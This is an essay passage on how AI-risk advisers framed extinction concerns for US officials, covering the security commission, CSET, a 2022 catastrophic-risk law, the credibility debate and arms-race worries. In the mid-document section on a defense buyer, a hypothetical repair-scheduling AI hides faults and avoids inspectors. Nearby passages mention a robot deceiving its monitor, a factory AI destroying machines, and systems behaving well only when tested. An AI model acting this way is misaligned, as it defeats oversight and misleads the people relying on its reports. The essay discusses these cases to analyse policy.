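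The commission gave AGI only slight attention in its introductory essay, *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, listing work toward more general AI as one of several research directions and describing existing systems as narrow. But Maykish, Bajraktari and colleagues (2024) wrote in *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways* that many on their team had been following AGI since their early days at the commission. An omission from a document is therefore weak evidence about the people behind it. Their interest in AGI does not show that they feared extinction, because people can follow AGI closely in the hope that their country builds it first.

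In its report, the commission treated safety mainly as a condition for using AI. In *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, it warned that if systems often failed, leaders would not adopt them, operators would not use them and Congress would not fund them. It called for research on robustness and interpretability, continuous testing, and the ability to monitor systems while they run. A researcher worried about extinction would have welcomed most of these measures, though perhaps not the aim of faster military adoption of AI.

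CSET's writers discussed the technical problems in more detail. The introduction to CSET's 2021 series *Key Concepts in AI Safety* defined AI safety as technical work to make systems "operate safely and reliably". It divided the field into robustness (working in unfamiliar conditions), assurance (being open to human analysis and understanding) and specification (doing what the designer intended). Arnold and Toner used the same three categories and credited them to DeepMind's safety team. The categories could cover the original worry, since a system with the wrong goal is a specification failure and a system that nobody can stop is an assurance failure. But they applied equally to Arnold and Toner's first example, a skin-cancer app that performs badly on dark skin.

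In Arnold and Toner's largest scenario, an American missile-defense system mistakes glare over the Bering Strait for incoming missiles and fires interceptors. Chinese commanders think they are under attack and order a retaliatory strike, which could start a war. Arnold and Toner considered only technology that already existed or probably soon would, which excluded superintelligence. That was a reasonable choice for a brief on accidents, and it suited the audience. Toner discussed the brief with *National Defense*, a defense-industry magazine, according to CSET's *Algorithmic Warfare*.

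The 2022 act is the main exception to the pattern. The bill, which Senators Portman and Peters proposed five months before ChatGPT's release, defined existential risk as "the risk of human extinction" and asked for expert estimates of its likelihood over the next 30 years. In *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, the Federation of American Scientists openly supported the proposal as a response to existential threats, a term it also applied to climate change and pandemics. Evidently a senator could mention extinction without ridicule, at least in a bill that also covered asteroids and supervolcanoes.

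AI had a less settled place in the effort. *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, a press release from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, referred to "AI systems gone awry" and quoted Portman on "runaway uses" of AI. Both phrases could suggest loss of control. The press release also described the danger as people abusing AI. The committee's formal report on the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) included only misuse, describing AI as a technology that might be "abused" in ways that pose catastrophic risk.

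Congress also softened the wording about extinction. The original bill covered threats that could destroy civilization "or lead to human extinction". The corresponding definition in the law, which is now part of the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title, refers instead to the failure of critical infrastructure or significant harm to civilization. The law's separate definition of existential risk still mentions extinction. The committee reported that the August 2022 amendment incorporated technical advice from agencies and clarified some terms, so the change may have been ordinary drafting rather than nervousness about the subject.

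Neither the committee's report nor the press release credits safety-motivated researchers with the act. The committee cited the Global Challenges Foundation and the National Intelligence Council, and Portman gave the COVID-19 pandemic as his reason for concern. Pielke (2024) reported in *Global Existential Risks* that the Department of Homeland Security published its first assessment under the law in the autumn of 2024. The law had required it by December 2023.

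### Restating the worry about control for a defense buyer

A hypothetical case illustrates what an adviser gave up by making the argument in security terms. The adviser fears that a highly capable AI system will pursue the wrong goal and resist correction, but is meeting with an official who buys software for the Air Force and wants to know whether a new product will work.

The product schedules aircraft repairs and is instructed to maximize the share of aircraft that the maintenance database rates as ready to fly. In training, the software learns to raise this rating by classifying serious faults as minor ones. Ratings fall after human inspections, so it also begins to schedule aircraft in ways that avoid inspectors, although nobody programmed it to hide anything.

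The adviser can now give the official practical advice without mentioning superintelligence. The Air Force should check whether more aircraft can really fly, have inspectors choose aircraft independently of the software, test it in unusual conditions, keep a manual override and report failures to other users. Each part of the original worry has a counterpart in this advice, but the counterpart is usually weaker:

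| Original worry | Version for the buyer | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| The system pursues a goal slightly different from the intended one | The software improves the rating instead of the aircraft | Very little |
| It resists correction, because correction would stop it from reaching its goal | It avoids inspections that lower the rating | The claim that almost any goal would give a capable system a reason to do this |
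| It is more capable than its overseers, who may be unable to stop it | Operators trust it too much or notice the problem too late | The claim that the danger grows as the system improves |
| Everyone could die | Aircraft crash or cannot fly | The scale of the harm, and the fact that nobody could learn from it afterward |

Arnold and Toner did something similar with a fictional chip factory. Its managers tell an AI system to minimize unplanned outages on the packaging line. The system destroys the expensive machines that make the chips, so that the packaging line never starts and never has an outage. The example clearly illustrates how a machine could do terrible damage while following its instructions. The brief also mentions a robot that learned in the laboratory to trick its human monitor, and the possibility that a system could learn to resist control during training. These points make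 up most of the argument that AI could cause human extinction, but Arnold and Toner never connected them, and a reader who did not already know the argument would have had little reason to do so.

Their example of resistance to control also gives the resistance a different cause from the one in Bostrom's argument. Faulty wiring causes a glitch in an airliner's heading indicator, and the autopilot banks hard in response. The pilots pull back on the control wheel, but a stabilization feature dampens their sudden movements and the plane crashes. The autopilot has no goal that the pilots threaten, and engineers could remove the stabilization feature after the first crash. In Bostrom's argument, a system resists because losing control would prevent it from achieving some other goal, and removing one feature would not take away that reason.

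This difference affects the remedies. Arnold and Toner explained that nobody can test a modern AI system exhaustively, because there are too many possible situations. More tests and better tools for understanding the system would help with that problem. But a system capable enough to recognize a test might behave well until it was in use, so passing its tests would be weak evidence of safety. A defense buyer would consider a product that passes every test the best one available, but someone worried about loss of control would not know whether it was safe or had behaved well only because it recognized the tests.

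The reliability argument also shifts attention to systems the government buys, where an official can refuse a bad product, return it or insist on repairs. The original worry includes systems the government never buys, such as one that escapes control inside the company training it. An official who buys aircraft software has no authority over that company's laboratory. The reliability argument can therefore fully persuade an official and still leave no one in government responsible for the most feared case.

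### The convergence argument

The usual defense of substitute arguments is that the same policies help whether or not the extreme fears are right. If so, officials who adopt a policy to prevent crashes also reduce the risk of extinction, and it hardly matters which reason persuaded them. The Obama administration used this reasoning in 2016 to set superintelligence aside. Arnold and Toner argued more mildly that their proposals would also make AI more trustworthy and beneficial.

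A small calculation shows when this works. Suppose a policy costs *c* and brings a benefit *b* by preventing ordinary accidents and misuse. If the extreme fears are right, which has probability *p*, it brings a further benefit *B*. Its expected benefit is therefore *b* + *pB*.

- If *b* is greater than *c*, the policy is worthwhile even if *p* is zero. The adviser does not need to mention extinction.
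- If *c* is greater than *b* but less than *b* + *pB*, the policy is worthwhile only because of the extreme fears. An adviser who leaves them out has no adequate argument for it.

A hypothetical testing program that costs $100 million and prevents $300 million in accident damage is worth having even without considering existential risk. A long halt to AI development that costs $100 billion and prevents only $10 billion in ordinary accident damage would make sense only if the expected benefit of reducing existential risk were more than $90 billion. If the halt had a 1 percent chance of preventing human extinction, human survival would have to be worth more than $9 trillion. Many people would think it worth far more than that, but they can't take it into account if nobody mentions the risk of extinction.

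People could support many of the AI policies proposed before 2023, including testing, without agreeing about superintelligence. Arnold and Toner wanted a shared record of accidents, federal money for safety research, a national facility for testing AI, and international cooperation that might include China. The National Security Commission on AI also wanted research and testing. Its chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* recommended that only humans be able to authorize the use of nuclear weapons and that the United States discuss the risk of AI-driven escalation with Russia and China. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* singled out battlefield decision-making as an area where the commission worried about rapid weaponization.

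The two views agree less on how much to do. The commission asked how much confidence in a machine is enough "in the given circumstance". An occasional failure may be acceptable in repair software because people can correct it, but one failure might be too many in a system that could permanently escape control. Both views favor testing, but one may justify a few weeks of it and the other several years, or not building the system until a reliable test exists.

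A substitute argument is also weaker when the lesser danger has a different remedy. A government worried about misuse can restrict a powerful system to a few trusted users. This makes it harder for a terrorist to get help with a biological weapon, but it gives the trusted users no better way to control the system. Similarly, the 2022 act, as introduced, called for an assessment of extinction risk but also required plans to supply food, water and shelter after a catastrophe and to keep the government running. Such plans could save many lives after a pandemic or an AI-aided attack on the power grid, but they would be useless if no one survived.

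The two sets of concerns can lead to opposite policies. An argument from competition with China supports faster American development unless the adviser adds a reason for restraint, as Danzig did. Critics have charged that arguments from competition helped feed a race. The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons partly because nobody could verify compliance and it expected Russia and China to make empty promises. Someone who feared an uncontrolled race to superintelligence might agree that verification was impossible at the time but conclude that governments urgently needed to make it possible. The commission did recommend research on verifying future arms-control agreements, so the positions overlapped there. But it treated verification as a condition for accepting limits on certain weapons, without the added urgency of a danger that might kill the winner of the race too.

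A final difficulty is that an official may think the problem is already solved. The commission judged that existing Defense Department procedures could ensure safe and reliable autonomous weapons. That almost completely answers an adviser who has argued only that the department needs reliable products. To continue the argument, the adviser would have to explain why a reliable product, bought through a sound procedure, might still belong to a line of technology that people could eventually lose the ability to stop.

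## The credibility argument for caution

The usual defense of the norm of caution is that advisers who talked about extinction would have lost the trust of officials, and with it any influence over AI policy. Laid out as premises, the argument goes like this:

1. Officials would have dismissed talk of extinction.
2. Their dismissal would have spread to other advocates, and to proposals that were sound for other reasons.
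3. Advisers who saved their credibility could spend it later, when it mattered more.
4. Their silence would not itself cost them credibility.

The credibility argument for caution depends on four assumptions. The first is that officials would have dismissed warnings about existential risk. If they would have listened, advisers had no reason to be cautious. The second is that a dismissal would have hurt other advisers as well as the person who spoke. If it hurt only the speaker, each adviser could decide whether to take the risk, and nobody had grounds to ask colleagues for silence. The third is that advisers would eventually use the credibility they preserved, since it is worth little otherwise. The fourth is that officials would not distrust quiet advisers once they learned what worried them. If they did, caution would destroy the credibility it was meant to protect.

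### Official and public reactions to the idea

The case for caution depends on the risk that raising extinction could make an official stop listening to an adviser altogether. If the official finds the argument about extinction unconvincing but still wants the adviser's opinion on computer chips, the adviser has lost little by trying.

The best-documented official reaction from the period is *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the Obama administration's National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. The council mentioned extinction but thought such concerns should have "little impact on current policy".

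Much of the council's reasoning was about timing. It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that AGI was at least decades away, and the cover letter called AGI "very unlikely" within 20 years. A footnote gave expert estimates ranging from 2030 to centuries ahead. The footnote also cited the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, which took 40 years. The council doubted that a sudden explosion of machine intelligence was likely or even possible. Still, it thought prudence required "some attention" to harmful superintelligence, and it favored research on longer-term capabilities and ways to manage them.

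The council would probably have left the subject out if it had found it ridiculous. It disagreed with the people who were worried, but an adviser who expected AGI around 2030 was still within the range in its footnote. It had also asked for public comments and received 161, and MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) highlighted the ones about safety. Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, had signed the cover letter with the president's science adviser. She went further after leaving office, saying, according to Shen (2017), that the "robot apocalypse" Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were talking about "could happen", and that broader participation in technology might help to prevent it.

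The Pentagon's scientific advisers in JASON were much ruder when they called claims of an existential threat "at best uninformed" in January 2017. According to Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, JASON thought the fears came from dire predictions about AGI, a small area of research that was not where the field was advancing fastest. JASON advised the Defense Department in *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* to keep its investment in AGI "modest" and to put significant money into AI that helps people do their jobs.

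JASON's reports don't set policy, but officials use them as a "reality check", as Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists told Motherboard. The study's briefings had come largely from academics, so an official who phoned a computer science professor for a second opinion would probably have heard something similar. Calling a claim uninformed also judges the people who make it, so the JASON study gives stronger evidence than the White House report does that a junior adviser could lose standing by mentioning extinction.

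The study also helps to explain why advisers turned to arguments about reliability, which JASON took seriously. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, JASON called the difficulty of validating neural networks "a serious issue" and a potential roadblock to their military use. When Motherboard asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about the study, he agreed that existential threats were unlikely in the near term and called the imminent issue of autonomous weapons "crucial".

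At least one leading politician was less skeptical than the scientists. In *What Happened*, her memoir of the 2016 campaign, Clinton cited the warnings of Musk, Hawking, Bill Gates and Sam Altman with approval. She recalled her staff's fear that she would bring up "the rise of the robots" in Iowa and added, "Maybe I should have." Her aides had some reason to be nervous, since the news site Inverse described her as "dipping her toe into the A.I.-will-destroy-us-all pool" when the book came out. But they were protecting a candidate from voters and reporters, whereas a think-tank researcher usually spoke to officials in private. The passage is more useful as a reminder that an adviser had to get past such aides to reach a politician who might have been sympathetic.

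The data on the public is better. Rethink Priorities, a research organization that works with effective altruist groups, tested several descriptions of the movement's causes, partly with money from Open Philanthropy. In one test, about 1,400 US adults rated how much they liked or disliked a movement that promoted giving resources to each cause. For every cause, about half of them read a moderate description and the rest read a more controversial one. For AI risk, the moderate description was about making advanced AI safe through research and regulation, while the controversial one was about threats from AI that "could threaten the extinction of humanity".

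People generally liked the controversial descriptions less, but the difference depended heavily on the cause. It was large for factory farming and the welfare of digital minds but absent for climate change and pandemics, even though the controversial description of pandemics mentioned "the destruction of humanity". Rethink Priorities suggested that COVID-19 might have made talk of deadly pandemics sound less alarmist. If so, people may object more to unfamiliar extinction scenarios than to the mention of extinction itself. Rethink Priorities did not single out AI risk as a cause for which the difference was either large or absent.

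Two other tests compared names. Among about 2,100 US adults, "global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well with or without an explanation, while "existential security" did poorly as a name. About 1,200 UK adults rated "AI safety" at 6.00 on a seven-point scale and global catastrophic risk reduction at 5.95. They gave 4.75 to longtermism, the view that influencing the distant future is a key moral priority. These results support an adviser's choice to talk about AI safety instead of future generations.

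They also suggest that insiders should not be too confident about what outsiders will find strange. Forecasters on the prediction site Manifold bet on six of the comparisons and got four wrong, each time underestimating AI safety, pandemic preparedness or global catastrophic risk reduction.

None of this measures how officials would have reacted in 2019. Rethink Priorities did the work after 2023, surveyed members of the public, and measured liking rather than trust. It warned that its samples could reliably detect only fairly large differences, and that it did not yet know whether the word "extinction" or something else in a description put people off.

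After the public warnings of 2023, nobody could say that only cranks worried about existential risk from AI. The idea had become respectable in Washington, but not much more persuasive to everyone there. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, attacked the one-sentence statement on extinction in *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* (2023). It complained that the signatories had offered "two terrifying analogies", and found it "odd" that so many scientists thought the threat as pressing as pandemics and nuclear war. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) calmly discussed everything from loss of control to extinction and concluded that more urgent harms should come first, which is close to what the White House had concluded in 2016.

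Many officials and their scientific advisers would have disagreed with warnings about existential risk from AI, some of them scornfully. But the argument for caution also assumes that they would then have ignored a well-prepared adviser on other subjects, and it is much less clear from the record that they would have.

### Poisoning the well

Poisoning the well means presenting an idea so badly that officials later dismiss better advocates of it. In a congressional office, it might happen like this:

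1. A staffer meets someone who says that AI will kill everyone, explains it badly and asks for something the office could never deliver.
2. The staffer has no time to check the argument and forms an opinion of the speaker instead.
3. The staffer remembers the speaker as one of the "robot people", and jokes about the meeting with friends in other offices.
4. A better advocate arrives who uses similar words or has the same funder, and the staffer makes the connection within a minute.
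5. The staffer also loses interest in the advocate's other proposals, such as a federal laboratory for testing AI, which might be worth having even if there were no risk of extinction.

Most of the damage falls on people other than the speaker, which would explain why some advocates wanted a say in what their colleagues told officials. Suppose ten advocates visit an office, each with a 10 percent chance of making a terrible impression, and one terrible impression is enough for the office to refuse to meet any of them again. The chance of that happening is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, compared with 10 percent if only one advocate goes. Each advocate can honestly think the risk of speaking is small, even though the combined risk is large.

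This calculation assumes that nobody can repair a bad impression. If a good meeting can make up for a bad one, ten visits may leave the office better informed than one would. Even if bad impressions last, they are a reason to send good speakers rather than nobody. Officials had already heard about killer machines from films and from Musk. If the most careful people stayed silent about extinction, officials would form their opinions of the subject from what less careful people said.

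Most of the evidence that poisoning happened is anecdotal. Habryka and Jimenez described colleagues' fear of it, but even a sincere and widespread fear can be mistaken. To demonstrate poisoning, one would want an official who rejected a good proposal because someone else had talked about extinction, or a comparison between offices that had heard such talk and offices that had not. Orpheus's meetings with staffers in May and June 2023 come closer to a test, but by then the public warnings were already in the news.

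In a 2016 dispute, scorn for the idea did turn into scorn for a person. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who thought Bostrom's fears were exaggerated, published an article quoting an anonymous fellow of the main American AI society who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. Dafoe and Russell (2016) answered him under their own names in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Etzioni then apologized in print and in an email to Bostrom, and wrote that he and his critics agreed on avoiding personal attacks. Speaking openly did Dafoe no obvious harm, since he went on to lead the AI governance center at Oxford. But this was an argument among professors, and being thought eccentric is less of a risk for them than for someone hoping for a job in a Senate office.

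Suspicion of advocates more clearly extended to a proposal in 2023, when Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley suggested requiring companies to get a license to work on advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, objected in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published that October. She expected experts with Open Philanthropy funding to push for licensing. She argued that only a few companies could meet the requirements, so licenses would entrench firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which had financial and personal links to Open Philanthropy and its main donor.

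Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that the rules would burden those companies and would help smaller developers, who built less dangerous systems and would not need to comply. Politico reported that many AI experts disagreed with him. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and a supposed ally of the network, had opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners".

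Raji and Levine disagreed about who would bear the cost of a license and who would face less competition, which doesn't depend on how likely extinction is. Although Raji considered the focus on extinction misguided, she distrusted licensing largely because of its backers' interests, and more caution in talking about extinction would not have changed that.

### Who gained access, and how they used it

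By autumn 2023, people from this network held many useful positions. Jason Matheny had left CSET for the Biden White House, where he oversaw policy on technology and national security, and then took the top job at RAND. Jeff Alstott, who had worked with him at the White House, was now at RAND too. Politico found Horizon fellows, whose salaries Open Philanthropy funded, working on AI or biosecurity for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the majority leader's top three lieutenants on AI legislation. Another fellow, who had come directly from OpenAI, worked for Senator Blumenthal. Other current and former fellows were at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and on two important congressional committees, one of which had hired its fellow permanently.

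Some senior people then became more direct. Alstott drew up a detailed licensing proposal and wrote in April 2023 that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. In September he testified to a Senate subcommittee about existential risks. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in *The Washington Post*. According to Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, Matheny appeared at a committee hearing in June 2023 with Dewey Murdick, by then the head of CSET. Murdick later testified with Alstott about long-term risks.

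This is the best evidence that saving credibility worked. A scientist from an old and respected defense think tank could frighten a Republican senator in a way that a stranger from a rationalist forum probably could not. But the openness was incomplete. Alstott's testimony concentrated on biosecurity, which mostly concerns misuse, and he asked recipients of his licensing proposal to keep it and his name "off the public internet". RAND said this was because the document was not yet final. Matheny was also the person who, according to Habryka, had given a senator a vague answer about apocalyptic risks.

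RAND also contributed to President Biden's executive order on AI, signed at the end of October 2023. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, described this role in a hostile letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He cited a second *Politico* investigation, from December 2023, which reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the requirement that developers of powerful models report on their training and safety tests. Cruz also pointed out that the order included all six recommendations from Alstott's testimony. A RAND spokesperson had described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

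It is hard to know how much of this access the advisers owed to caution. Matheny had run the intelligence community's research agency before CSET existed. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay the salaries of people who work in Congress and federal agencies, so a senator could get an AI specialist at no cost to the office. Both supporters and critics of the network told Politico that it had grown largely because so few Washington staff understood the technology. The fellows might therefore have found places even if their funder had talked regularly about extinction.

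Some officials also deny that they needed the network. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, told VentureBeat in January 2024 that the department's work on AI began long before "self-promoted 'effective altruists'" had influence in Washington. He said it was wrong to think that officials had not tracked the risks independently or were being duped. He was defending his own department's record, but he had been in a position to know.

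Waiting also carries a risk. Suppose a frank warning has a 5 percent chance of changing an official's mind today and a 20 percent chance once the adviser has earned the official's trust. Waiting is then better only if the adviser has more than a one in four chance of still being in a suitable post when the decision comes, with enough time left to act on it. Elections, job changes and rapid progress in AI all reduce that chance. Even if the warning succeeds, the resulting policy may not last. RAND researchers warned in 2024 that a new president could overturn the executive order, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

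### Whether silence cost credibility

By the time Politico published its investigation in October 2023, extinction was no longer an awkward subject. Critics of the network complained that it talked about extinction too much and that people in Congress did not know who was paying for the advice. These two objections often came from different people and have different implications for the norm of caution.

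Raji called the focus on speculative harms "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". She feared that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, called the network's view of AI "speculative science fiction" that bordered on fearmongering. He had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022, so an adviser who raised extinction in that White House would probably have met some contempt. Ian Bremmer, who runs the risk consultancy Eurasia Group, told VentureBeat that people who seriously think the world might end will naturally find all other dangers trivial. These objections support caution, because critics who consider extinction a distraction would also have objected to talk of it in 2019.

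Two specialists in government ethics had a different complaint, which did not depend on whether AI could cause extinction. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have policy interests. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI companies. He compared it to the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC funding foreign policy staff through a supposedly independent foundation.

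Horizon and Open Philanthropy rejected most of this. Remco Zwetsloot, who co-founded and ran Horizon, said the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", did not select people for their belief in long-term AI risks and did not direct them to particular offices. He did not answer when *Politico* asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Levine said Open Philanthropy had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, and that many of its grantees did not particularly share its concerns about catastrophe. RAND and CSET said donors had no influence over their conclusions. Spokespeople for Blumenthal and Heinrich said the senators made their own decisions.

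The one weak point in their position was a sentence that no longer appeared on Horizon's page about the fellowship. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". It also said there that the program valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview, but readers who already suspected concealment would have found the missing sentence telling.

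"Concealment" is too strong a word for the arrangement as a whole. *Politico* took many of its facts from Horizon's own website, which listed the fellows and where they worked, and Open Philanthropy published its grants. Fortune (2023) retold the story four days later and nevertheless described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence across Washington". People who never had a reason to look up public information may be surprised when they learn of it, and they can mistake their surprise for proof that someone was hiding it.

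Greater openness would have met some of the objections and made others worse:

| Critic | Main objection | Effect of talking openly about extinction earlier | Effect of prominently disclosing funders earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raji | Attention to extinction crowds out present harms and helps big AI companies | Probably worse | Little |
| Venkatasubramanian | The fears are science fiction, and the influence is "all kind of hidden" | Mixed | Would have met the complaint about hidden influence |
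| Stretton | Fellows work on issues in which their funder has an interest | None | Little, since he wanted them kept off such work |
| Skaggs | Horizon obscures where the fellows come from | Little | Would have met most of it |

Advisers who kept quiet about extinction could therefore have avoided much of the ethical criticism by making their funding obvious. The advocates of caution seem to have thought hard about the danger of sounding strange, but much less about looking secretive.

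Members of Congress also questioned the network's role. In January 2024, VentureBeat reported their concerns about a possible research partnership between RAND and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which Biden's executive order had directed to develop AI safety standards. Cruz wrote to RAND that September, demanding a detailed account of its part in the order, the names of everyone who had advised the government on it, and a list of staff whose pay came from other organizations. He wrongly described Open Philanthropy as the "charitable arm" of the AI companies; its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna.

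The network kept growing despite the scrutiny. A week after the first *Politico* story, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that several well-funded AI policy groups had appeared in recent months, most of them linked to effective altruism. But the questions continued for years. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* returned to Horizon's funding and its founders' earlier work at CSET. After Open Philanthropy changed its name in November 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* revisited the hiring of Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI. Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

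Cruz accused the administration of using vague "harms" as a pretext for controlling what Americans could say online, and of enlisting RAND to help. He did not accuse RAND of scaremongering about extinction. As evidence, he quoted Vice President Kamala Harris, who had given disinformation as an example when speaking about existential threats from AI. Safety-motivated researchers were not responsible for her choice of example, but many of them also spoke in general terms about harm and safety, which left opponents free to decide what those terms meant. Cruz might well have laughed at a plain warning that AI could kill everyone, but he could hardly have mistaken it for a plan to moderate social media.

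## Arms races, premature regulation and missing proposals as reasons for caution

The credibility argument depends on officials dismissing a warning about extinction. Some safety-motivated researchers feared instead that officials would believe the warning and respond badly. A government that thought AI could be overwhelmingly powerful might race to build it, or rush to regulate a technology that nobody yet understood. Other researchers hesitated because they had nothing useful to recommend. Even an adviser with a perfect reputation would have faced these problems, but not all of them are reasons to avoid the subject of extinction in particular.

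### The fear of starting a race

A warning about extinction includes a claim about power. If a superintelligent system could overpower humanity, an official may reason, then a country that controlled one could overpower its rivals. The warning could then backfire:

1. An adviser persuades officials that superintelligence is possible and would be decisive.
2. Officials find this easier to believe, or more useful, than the adviser's other claim, that nobody may be able to control it.
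3. They fund a crash program, and rival governments start their own.
4. Each program skimps on safety to avoid falling behind, so loss of control becomes more likely than if the adviser had said nothing.

According to Bensinger, MIRI muted its public messages for two decades out of a similar fear. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) discussed the worry in an academic paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, which they wrote in November 2017, a few months after China's government announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. They considered the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. The paper shared the best-paper award at a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society.

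Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh criticized the language of strategic advantage, which governments and companies were already using, and looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. A researcher could follow their advice about how to talk about powerful AI and still warn of extinction.

Whether such a warning encourages a race depends on how much of it officials accept. Suppose racing raises a country's chance of being first by *d*, and officials value being first at *V*. Racing also raises the chance of losing control by *r*, and losing control would do harm *D*. Racing looks worthwhile if *dV* is greater than *rD*.

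If racing raises a country's chance of winning by 20 percentage points and its officials value winning at 100 units, racing is worth 20 units to them when they ignore loss of control. If they also believe that racing adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would do 300 units of harm, the expected harm is 30 units and they should hold back. An adviser who talks only about the advantage raises officials' estimate of the value of winning (*V*), while one who also explains the danger raises their estimates of the added chance of disaster (*r*) and its harm (*D*).

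Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reached a similar conclusion about the United States. They argued that the assumptions behind a race (that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first) also imply that racing is extremely dangerous. On this view, a warning about superintelligence discourages a race if it covers both the military advantage and the danger, but encourages one if it mentions only the advantage.

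This reassurance fails if officials think losing to a rival is nearly as bad as extinction. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind. If the officials in the example valued winning at 300 units instead of 100, they would gain 60 units from racing and lose 30, so they would race even after hearing the full warning.

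Events after ChatGPT's release give the cautious side some support. According to the journalist Yi-Ling Liu in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Washington policy circles came to believe that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first, and they concluded that the United States had to get there before China. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. These officials had accepted the claim about AGI's power and treated it as a reason to hurry. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which the AI Now Institute reposted as *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, had objected to talk of AI doomsday partly on the grounds that the specter of an all-powerful machine "fuels competition between nations".

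According to Rendall and colleagues, official disbelief has another possible benefit, since a government that considers superintelligence science fiction is less likely to start a preventive war to stop a rival from building it. But the same disbelief may lead the government to underestimate the danger of losing control, which they say is crucial for policymakers to recognize.

### The same danger in arguments about China

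Some researchers avoided talking about extinction because they didn't want to encourage an arms race. But competition with China, one of the usual substitute arguments, is about strategic advantage, so it could also encourage a race.

The idea of an AI race had reached Washington by 2019 despite the silence there about extinction. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* quotes Michael Griffin, then a senior Pentagon official, who said in 2018, while arguing for more investment, that there might be an AI arms race but "we're not yet in it". In June 2019, Rogers wrote in *Have Strategists Drunk the "AI Race" Kool-Aid?* that some version of the US-China race had become close to an axiom among officials and analysts. Sam Altman had reportedly told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to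 keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

People from the network of safety-motivated researchers helped turn the race narrative into policy, though those researchers did not invent it. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Transformer, citing a report by *WIRED*, traces key work on these export controls to people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Jason Matheny and Ben Buchanan. Liu attributes the controls partly to a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance.

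Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that an early focus on preventing misuse of advanced AI in general "morphed" during 2021 and 2022 into a focus on China. The concern was that China, as an authoritarian state, might misuse AI or reach AGI first. An adviser who had chosen to discuss misuse because it was less inflammatory than existential risk could have ended up supporting the competition they had hoped to avoid.

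Opponents of regulation also used the China argument. Mark Zuckerberg told senators in 2018 that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI". "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, told Liu. That helps to explain why the argument appealed to both safety advocates and opponents of regulation.

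Much of this criticism comes from a small group. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote the 2018 paper with Cave, later called the narrative of a race to superintelligence a "dangerous fiction". He also co-wrote the research behind Liu's article, and Rendall and colleagues rely on both works. On the other hand, Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so Transformer had little financial reason to emphasize that network's role in the export controls.

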